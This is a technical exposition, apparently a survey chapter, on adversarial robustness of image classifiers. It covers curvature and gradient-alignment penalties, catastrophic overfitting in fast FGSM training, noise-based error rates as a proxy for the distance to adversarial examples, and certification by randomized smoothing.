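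| Gradient at x | ν | Distance to the error, by the gradient alone | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 12 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1.10 |

At ν = 1, halving the gradient doubles the predicted distance but increases the true one by only 5%. The linear and quadratic terms are equal at a distance of 2g/ν, and beyond that the gradient is a poor guide. Training that shrinks g without reducing ν also shrinks the range over which g is informative.

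Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove a version for many dimensions. If the loss is exactly quadratic, has to rise by c before an error occurs, and H has largest eigenvalue ν, then the smallest harmful perturbation has a Euclidean length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

This bound falls as ν grows. In one dimension it is exact and gives the last column of the table.

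But H is a local quantity too. If a loss stays constant until δ = 0.2 and then rises with slope 5, its gradient and second derivative at x are both zero, yet it has risen by 0.6 at δ = 0.32. ReLU networks can have such kinks, so a useful measure of curvature has to compare points some distance apart.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

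δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The FGSM perturbation is the worst one in an ℓ∞ ball if the loss is linear there. Computing it takes one gradient, so adversarial training with FGSM needs about twice as much computation per update as ordinary training, whereas seven-step PGD needs about eight times as much.

For years researchers considered single-step training ineffective because the resulting networks usually failed against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that it can work if the step starts from a random point in the perturbation ball. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

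| Attack used in training | Unchanged images | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

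The two networks at 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training. Within a couple of epochs, their accuracy under PGD fell to zero while they became more resistant to FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Here the network has overfitted to the FGSM attack, and it fails under PGD even on its training images.

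When the collapse doesn't happen, single-step training can produce real worst-case robustness. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues used networks small enough for an exact verifier, which proved the FGSM-trained network robust on 96.8% of test images at radius 0.1 and the PGD-trained network robust on 96.7%.

### What happens during the collapse

FGSM started from the image itself changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, and Wong and colleagues suspected that the network learns to resist only perturbations of this form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the ball, so that each pixel again changed by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so PGD training does not need varied perturbations to avoid the collapse.

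Their own explanation is that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping to the ball, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 has about the same Euclidean length as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with that smaller step did about as well as the random start (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping). But the random start only raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

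Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked one plain FGSM training run at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was nearly as good as the full search. Then accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at an image barely predicted the gradient nearby.

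The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where the cause was one filter that had become an edge detector and strongly amplified pixel noise. On an unchanged image, most of its ReLUs were off and contributed nothing to the gradient, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. This is the kinked loss from the example above. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters that were responsible.

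### Gradient alignment as a penalty

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the following term to the FGSM training loss:

λ · E over η [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x+η) ) ]

where η is uniform in the ball. This is an average over random perturbations, which usually miss the worst case. It works here because the collapse changes the gradient almost everywhere in the ball, not just in a few rare directions, so one random point is enough to detect it. Replacing the random point with the FGSM point made no substantial difference. And because the cosine ignores length, a network can't lower the penalty merely by shrinking its gradients.

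At 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.0% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, FGSM training alone scored 0% with or without a random start, while FGSM with GradAlign reached 28.9% and PGD training 33.2%. The two GradAlign figures fell to 44.5% and 20.6% under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure was considerably too high at the larger radius. The penalty needs double backpropagation, which made training three times slower than plain FGSM.

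On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so GradAlign brought no benefit. But FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255. This contradicts the CIFAR-10 results, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the compute to repeat the runs with other random seeds.

### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed that adversarial training greatly reduces the eigenvalues of H. To find out whether low curvature produces robustness or only accompanies it, they penalized curvature in a network that never trained on attacked images. Their method, CURE, starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Estimating this average well takes many draws, and most would be wasted because only a few eigenvalues are large. So they use a single direction that tends to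 have high curvature, z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖, and approximate Hz by the difference between two gradients. The penalty is

‖ ∇ₓL(x+hz) − ∇ₓL(x) ‖²

CURE thus replaces an average over all directions with a guess at the worst one. The guess is reasonable because, in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient had an average cosine of 0.43 with the top eigenvector of H, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction.

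The distance h determines how far from the image the penalty has an effect. The paper sets h to 1.5 and gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, which would mean changing each pixel by only 0.03 brightness levels. If the range were 0 to 1, the change would be 6.9 levels, close to the attack radius of 8. The 0 to 1 range seems more likely, since the paper explicitly argues for measuring curvature across a neighbourhood rather than at a point.

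CURE takes two backward passes per update, compared with around ten for a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for just 20 epochs to an already trained network. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy and a larger WideResNet 41.4%, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. On the WideResNet, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, so there was little sign of gradient masking.

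The result is compatible with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, although that paper attributed vulnerability to adversarial perturbations to networks being too linear. A linear loss with a steep slope is easy to attack, and adding upward curvature to the same slope makes it even easier to attack.

### Local linearity regularization

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

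γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x+δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓL(x) |

It follows immediately that, for every δ in the ball,

|L(x+δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Unlike the expansion, this inequality holds at any radius. To the slope it adds γ, which accounts for what a gradient penalty leaves out. But γ is a maximum over perturbations, which a search can only underestimate, so γ, like Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε), gives no certificate in practice.

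Local linearity regularization, or LLR, minimizes

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ₓL(x)|

where δ* is the point at which the search finds the largest error. Because LLR searches too, it saves time only if a short search is enough. Qin and colleagues found that it is. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with one or two PGD steps ended at 0.0% robust accuracy, with γ around 10. With four steps, it reached 45.9% and γ was around 0.1. When they used two steps to maximize the linearity error instead of the loss, the network reached 44.5%. The number of steps needed is not fixed, though: with a different learning-rate schedule and step size, Andriushchenko and Flammarion later got 48.4% from two-step adversarial training.

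The strongest attack in these tests, which predate AutoAttack, targets each wrong class in turn. Against it, a large WideResNet at 8/255 kept 52.8% accuracy when trained with LLR, 50.5% with TRADES and 49.8% with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues also retested CURE on a slightly smaller network, where the original version scored 37.6% and their version with a smooth activation function scored 45.4%.

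On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps had 47.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training with 30 steps had 39.7%. LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 TPU cores, and adversarial training took 36. The accuracies were measured on 1,000 images with a weaker attack, because trying all 1,000 classes took too long. At 16/255, LLR was no more robust than adversarial training (6.1% against 6.3%), and its accuracy on unchanged images was lower (51.2% against 64.1%). Requiring the loss to be nearly linear over such a large ball apparently restricts the network too much for it to classify well.

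### Consequences for gradient and Fisher penalties

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared three penalties added to FGSM training on CIFAR-10, tuning the weight of each. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Penalty added to FGSM training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the gradient | 46.7 ± 1.3% | 13.6 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 47.3 ± 0.2% | 25.4 ± 0.3% |
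| GradAlign | 47.6 ± 0.2% | 28.9 ± 0.7% |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, both penalties that compare gradients at two points were stable, but the spread in the gradient penalty's results suggests that only some of its runs collapsed. Keeping the gradient small at the image did not reliably keep the loss well behaved 16/255 away.

FGSM training is an extreme case, because bending the loss to make the single step miss directly lowers the training objective. A pure gradient penalty neither encourages nor prevents this bending, which is consistent with the extra curvature in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalized Swin transformer.

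The input Fisher matrix has the same limitation. For a softmax classifier with the usual loss,

H = F(x) + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

where zₖ are the logits and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. F(x) is therefore the part of the curvature that remains if the logits are treated as linear functions of the input. In a ReLU network they are linear except where a unit switches, so H equals F(x) at almost every input. Even the full Hessian then contains nothing about units that are off at x and switch on inside the ball, and those were the units that caused the collapse in the four-filter network. An appendix by Qin and colleagues uses F to show that a small γ also limits the slope, provided the quadratic approximation is good. The reverse does not hold, since a small F(x) puts no limit on γ.

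A penalty on g or F(x) is thus reliable only within the radius where the loss stays close to its expansion, and that radius cannot be determined from the penalty's value. Measuring gradient alignment requires one additional gradient per image, so anyone who trains with a derivative penalty could monitor it.

### Predicting and preventing the collapse since 2025

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, connect the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel equally, even where the gradient is almost zero. Mehouachi and Jabari replace FGSM with the best single step for an ℓp ball, which points along the gradient when p = 2 and becomes FGSM when p is very large. The collapse still occurred with p at 32 or above, but it came later. Low values of p prevented it but gave less robustness. Their method therefore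 lowers p whenever the gradient becomes concentrated.

Part of the benefit may come simply from shorter perturbations. At the same ε, an ℓp ball is smaller than an ℓ∞ ball. For CIFAR-10 images and p = 32, the longest allowed perturbation is 78% as long as an FGSM step, equivalent to FGSM at about 6/255, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown that shorter steps help. Mehouachi and Jabari also show that repeated ℓ2 steps converge to the worst perturbation if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ < 1. As in the one-dimensional example, a smaller gradient with the same curvature means a smaller safe radius.

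Other methods avoid double backpropagation by changing the random start. N-FGSM draws the start from a range wider than the ball (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) and skips the clipping step (*SORA*, 2026). On CIFAR-10, *FastAT Benchmark* reports 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, almost the same as GradAlign's 48.0%. N-FGSM's perturbations can be longer than those of FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help only by shortening perturbations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another account, in which the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as it would to the trigger pattern in poisoned training data.

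*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of the collapse, based on a plain FGSM run whose weights were saved every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions gave some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, but that was too fast for a check once per epoch to catch reliably. Testing with a weak attack would have missed the collapse, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

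Pan also followed the straight line from a still-robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The training loss therefore does little to move gradient descent back toward the robust weights. The proposed fix is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and to reset the weights to their running average if that accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value. In one run, a 10-point threshold delayed the reset by an epoch, and the run ended at 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.6%.

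The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan combines the reset with a stronger single-step method that penalizes differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. That method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training with weight averaging, and training took about half as long. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In one other run, robustness on the test images disappeared while accuracy under PGD on the held-out images stayed high, so the check would not have triggered a reset.

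## Error rates in Gaussian noise as a measure of distance to the nearest mistake

The penalties in the previous sections rely on derivatives, and they fail when the derivatives at an image are a poor guide to the loss around it. Counting a model's mistakes on randomly perturbed copies of an image requires only the model's answers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that this count predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial perturbation. The prediction is exact for linear models and fairly accurate for many image classifiers. Errors in noise are good evidence that an adversarial perturbation is close, but a lack of errors is poor evidence that none is.

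### The half-space relation

Suppose a linear two-class model with weight vector w classifies an image x₀ correctly. The decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to w, at a distance d from the image. If noise does not change the correct label, every point beyond the plane is an error, so the errors fill a half-space.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Only the component of the noise along w moves the image toward or away from the plane. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the image has. The noisy image is an error if the component carries it farther than d toward the plane, which has probability

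μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% error rate in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noise vector has length σ√n = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than the length of a typical noise vector, even though the model withstands 99% of perturbations of that length. In three dimensions, typical noise would have length 0.17 and would not reach the boundary. The relation between the error rate, σ and the distance to the nearest error is the same in both cases. Additional dimensions only make the noise longer, and almost all of the added length runs parallel to the boundary.

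### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had studied the closely related problem of how far one must move in a random direction to reach the boundary. A random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√n along w, so for a linear model this distance is about d√n. They also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, and found that it must be about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. If m is 1% of n, this is only ten times the minimum, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still be dangerous.

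The predictions for subspaces were accurate on real networks. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest successful perturbations were on average 4% longer than predicted for VGG-19, an ImageNet network, and 10% longer for a small CIFAR-10 network. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found the same scaling in the success rate of PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Success depended almost entirely on ε√(m/n) for attacks of ℓ2 length ε, and on εm/n for ℓ∞ attacks.

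A single random direction (m = 1) is a harder test of the linear approximation because the path to the boundary is so long. Over a sideways distance of d√n, a boundary with curvature κ departs from a plane by about ½κnd², which is small compared with d only if κd is much smaller than 1/n. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5nd/m times a constant no smaller than 1. For one random direction on CIFAR-10, that is more than 15,000 times d. The approximation may hold even when this sufficient condition fails, but their systematic checks went no lower than subspaces with 1% of the dimensions.

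### The isoperimetric inequality

One theorem about noise needs no assumption about the boundary. Let E be a set of errors of any shape, and let μ be the probability that noise around x₀ lands in it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for every r ≥ 0,

P( distance from x₀+δ to E ≤ r ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

with equality when E is a half-space. So among all error sets with the same μ, a half-space keeps the noisy images as far from errors as possible. If μ is below one half, setting r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0) = ½. The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before.

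If a model misclassifies 1% of images under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 84% lie within 0.33. These limits apply to any architecture or training method, and only a lower error rate in noise can raise them.

But the inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from the noisy images, not from the clean one. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. The length of the noise has a mean of 5.54 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. The median noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's bound, while the clean image is 5.71 from one. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but only experiments can show that.

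### When a noise test finds no errors

Under the half-space model, the error rate falls extremely fast as the distance to the boundary increases. The table shows how many noisy copies of one image a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| Distance to the boundary | Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Noisy copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 131 |
| 0.3 | 0.135% | about 2,200 |
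| 0.4 | 0.0032% | about 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | about 10 million |

Seeing no errors in 2,200 noisy copies of an image is fairly good evidence that no flat decision boundary lies within 0.3 of the image, but it is almost no evidence about whether one lies at 0.5, a common ℓ2 radius for attacks on CIFAR-10. PGD can search within that radius using a few hundred passes through the network.

Larger noise helps to some extent. At σ = 0.25, a boundary at distance 0.5 causes errors in 2.3% of noisy copies. But the noise then has a typical length of 13.9, and the distance estimate is right only if the boundary stays flat that far from the image.

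Even these numbers rest on the assumption that the errors fill a half-space. If the nearest errors form a small pocket or a narrow cone, noise of any scale may almost never hit them. A model can then make no errors in a noise test and still have an adversarial perturbation arbitrarily close to the input.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space relation on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. For most images, the distance d to the nearest error found was close to the linear prediction, d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD can overestimate the distance to the nearest error but never underestimate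 it, so an imperfect search may account for part of that deviation.

Another test of the isoperimetric inequality used 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per image. All five networks were already close to the limit it sets. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

Individual images can deviate substantially from the prediction. On one CIFAR-10 image, the network classified 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 as a frog. The relation predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.115, and PGD found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which would correspond to an error rate of 2.1%.) On a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle, which implies a distance of 0.247. PGD found a poodle error at 0.189, but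 when it could target any wrong class, it found an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would turn 38% of noisy copies into errors. The paper does not report the share classified as an indri, so it is unclear whether those errors were common or the boundary curved away.

### Noise training and adversarial training

If errors in noise and adversarial perturbations are closely related, training on noisy images should help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it does, though only moderately. Both noise training and adversarial training increased the amount of noise a network tolerated and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

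Networks trained with noise also still misclassify many noisy test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies of each image for roughly 40% of test images. The half-space relation predicts an error within a distance of 0.31 from each of those images.

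Robustness to Gaussian noise does not extend to every other average-case change. Under the strongest contrast reduction, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate, and one trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 was 19.4% accurate.

### An MNIST exception and a check for masking

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to this relation. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations far better than an ordinary network but does worse in Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.3, its accuracy is 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. The gap is larger in pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels (27.5% against 81.4%).

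The likely reason is that the network learned to threshold its input. Suppose it treats each pixel as black below 0.5 and white above. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3, the radius that Mądry and colleagues used, cannot move a fully black or white pixel across the threshold. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is unbounded and moves about 5% of these pixels across, or about 37 of the 784 pixels in an image. A noise test would therefore wrongly rank this network as less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the ordinary one.

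The noise test correctly identified a different group of defences as ineffective. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues, among others, had already broken, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and randomly resizing and padding the image. These defences had stopped attacks only by making gradients useless, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did. The test takes very little computation and does not use gradients, so gradient masking does not hide errors. A defence that does not improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect, although the MNIST network shows that such a defence may still work.

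### Why small noise is a weak training signal

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noise does during training when σ is small. Expand the network's output y(x+δ) in powers of δ and average the squared error over the noise. The first-order terms cancel because the noise has mean zero. Two second-order terms remain. One contains the squared first derivatives of y. The other multiplies the second derivative of y by the difference between the output and the target. With plenty of data, the best output is the average target for the given input, so that difference averages to nearly zero and the second term drops out. Training on noise is then equivalent to adding the penalty

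½σ² Σₖ ‖∇ₓyₖ‖²

where k runs over the outputs. For the cross-entropy loss, Bishop divides each term by yₖ(1−yₖ). In a two-class model with a single output y, this gives

½σ² ‖∇ₓy‖² / (y(1−y)) = ½σ² tr F

where F is the input Fisher information matrix. So noise training with small σ is a trace penalty with weight σ²/2, and a network can lower it by becoming more confident, as with any other trace penalty.

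According to formulas from Terzi and colleagues, the worst small perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image produces 341 to 3,072 times as much KL divergence as noise of the same typical length does on average. The ratio is nλmax/tr F, where n is the input dimension and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F. For K classes, it is at least n/(K−1). They conclude that noise becomes a less efficient regularizer as the input dimension grows, because it leaves the network highly sensitive in many directions.

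The trainer can compensate with longer noise. The loss that noise adds grows with the square of its length, so on CIFAR-10 the noise must be between 18 and 55 times as long as the worst perturbation. At the upper figure, √n, the noise's standard deviation σ equals the perturbation's length ε, so matching an attack of length 0.5 would require σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Such noise is far too large for Bishop's expansion and hides much of the picture. Even at σ = 0.25, Ford and colleagues' network, trained and tested at that noise level, was down to 62.2% accuracy.

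Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *PRBench* that error rates in noise can in practice be a weak signal of the distance to the nearest mistake. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball. The noise results cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Unchanged images | Noise up to ±0.03 | Noise up to ±0.12 | AutoAttack |
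|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

At the smaller noise level, the error rates of a network with no robust accuracy and one with 46% differ by only half a percentage point. Larger noise distinguishes them much better. The half-space relation helps to explain why the network trained with noise has no robust accuracy. Uniform noise of ±0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017 per coordinate, and the sum of its many small contributions along w is very nearly Gaussian. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 would then produce about four errors per billion samples, so training would practically never encounter such an error. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.03 can have a Euclidean length of 1.66.

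### When noise training works well

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a task on which noise training was an excellent defence. They generated 66 million 60×60-pixel drawings of curves and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A PGD attack with an ℓ2 length of 0.15 cut the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%. Most of the remaining mistakes were on drawings close to the true class boundary, which people also find difficult.

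Kindermans and Staats point to the amount of accurately labelled data, which is far more than ImageNet has. The size of the noise relative to the attack probably also matters. A flat boundary at distance 0.15 causes errors in 3% of samples at σ = 0.08, or about 15 in each training batch of 512 images. The same error rate for an attack of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would require σ = 0.27, which makes a natural photograph hard to classify. The longest perturbation in the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 would require σ = 0.93, almost the full range from black to white.

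Higher resolution made the defence less effective. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings and also doubled the attack length, which kept the average change per pixel the same. The noise-trained model's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the natural data grows exponentially with the size of the attack, and covering it can require even more training data.

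### Recent measures based on noise

Estimating an error rate by sampling is slow even when errors are fairly common. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image for a stable estimate on small networks. They replaced most of the sampling with a version of the half-space relation for several classes. For each wrong class i, let gᵢ(x) be the predicted class's logit minus class i's logit. If the logits are linear, the boundary with class i is gᵢ/‖∇gᵢ‖ away. A Gaussian formula then combines these distances and corrects for noise that crosses several boundaries at once.

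For 50 CIFAR-10 images, sampling took 20 minutes on a graphics card and the formula took 2 seconds. A more accurate version of the formula, which averages the logits and gradients over five noisy copies, took 6 seconds. Both versions became less accurate as σ grew, and the theory predicts larger errors for more curved boundaries.

The faster formula in effect reverses Ford and colleagues' inference. It estimates the distance to each boundary from the gradient and derives the error rate from that distance, so it cannot provide independent evidence about the distance. Its use of gradients also removes the main advantage of noise as a check for gradient masking. Han and colleagues recommend the measure for understanding models and data. Their estimates show, for example, that a CIFAR-10 network is much less robust to noise on airplanes than on frogs. They regard adversarial robustness as the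 better standard for security.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) treat the network as a black box. They repeatedly add noise to a test set and report the smallest value that the mean squared error stays below with 95% probability. They repeat this for noise levels σ from 0 to 1 to produce a robustness curve, which shows how quickly the error grows. The 95% probability is over random draws of noise, so an attacker who chooses the perturbation can exceed the bound every time.

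All these measures also require the tester to choose a noise distribution, although the disturbances a model encounters in use rarely follow a known one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed distribution with a conservative one that is learned. The result is closer to the worst case but is still an average over perturbations.

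## Randomized smoothing: turning an average over noise into a guarantee

A low error rate in noise does not rule out a nearby adversarial perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by changing the model. They run a network on many noisy copies of an image and predict the most common class. For this new classifier, the half-space relation becomes a theorem, and the share of copies assigned to the most common class gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

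### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, perturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x+η) = c )

Suppose that f returns the most likely class with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g makes the same prediction at every point closer to x than the Euclidean distance

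R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, R is 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error. For g, the expression is a certificate regardless of the shape of f's errors or f's size and architecture.

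### The half-space as the worst base classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. For a fixed perturbation δ, the prediction stays at A if f returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x+δ. But we know only that f returns A for at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The proof therefore considers the worst f that meets this condition, which is the one that returns A for the smallest share of the noisy copies of x+δ.

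The opponent has to give class A a region that contains a share p_A of the noise around x, and wants that region to contain as little as possible of the noise around x+δ. The best region consists of the points z where the second density is smallest relative to the first. For two Gaussians, the ratio of the densities is

exp( (δᵀ(z−x) − ½‖δ‖²) / σ² )

The ratio grows in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it, so the region with the lowest ratios is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. To contain a share p_A of the noise around x, the half-space must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. Moving the noise by δ brings its centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share of votes for A falls to

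Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.25 can reduce the vote for A to 91% at worst, and one of length 0.5 to 63%. The argument is known in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

The half-space is itself a possible base classifier, so nobody can derive a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. Earlier proofs for the same procedure, based on differential privacy and information theory, gave smaller radii. If f is a two-class linear model, g equals f and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

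For other base classifiers, R can be far smaller than the distance within which g's prediction stays the same. Cohen and colleagues construct an f on a line that gives one answer inside an interval around the input and a different answer everywhere outside it. Slightly more than half of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so g returns the outside answer at the input, as it does at every other point on the line. No perturbation can change g's prediction, yet R can be arbitrarily close to zero.

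### Why an average is enough here

The rare errors that a noise test misses do not harm a smoothed classifier, because they are too few to change the result of the vote. The base network f may well have an adversarial perturbation of length 0.01 at an image where g has a certified radius of 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it does not protect a user who certifies g but then runs f once on each image.

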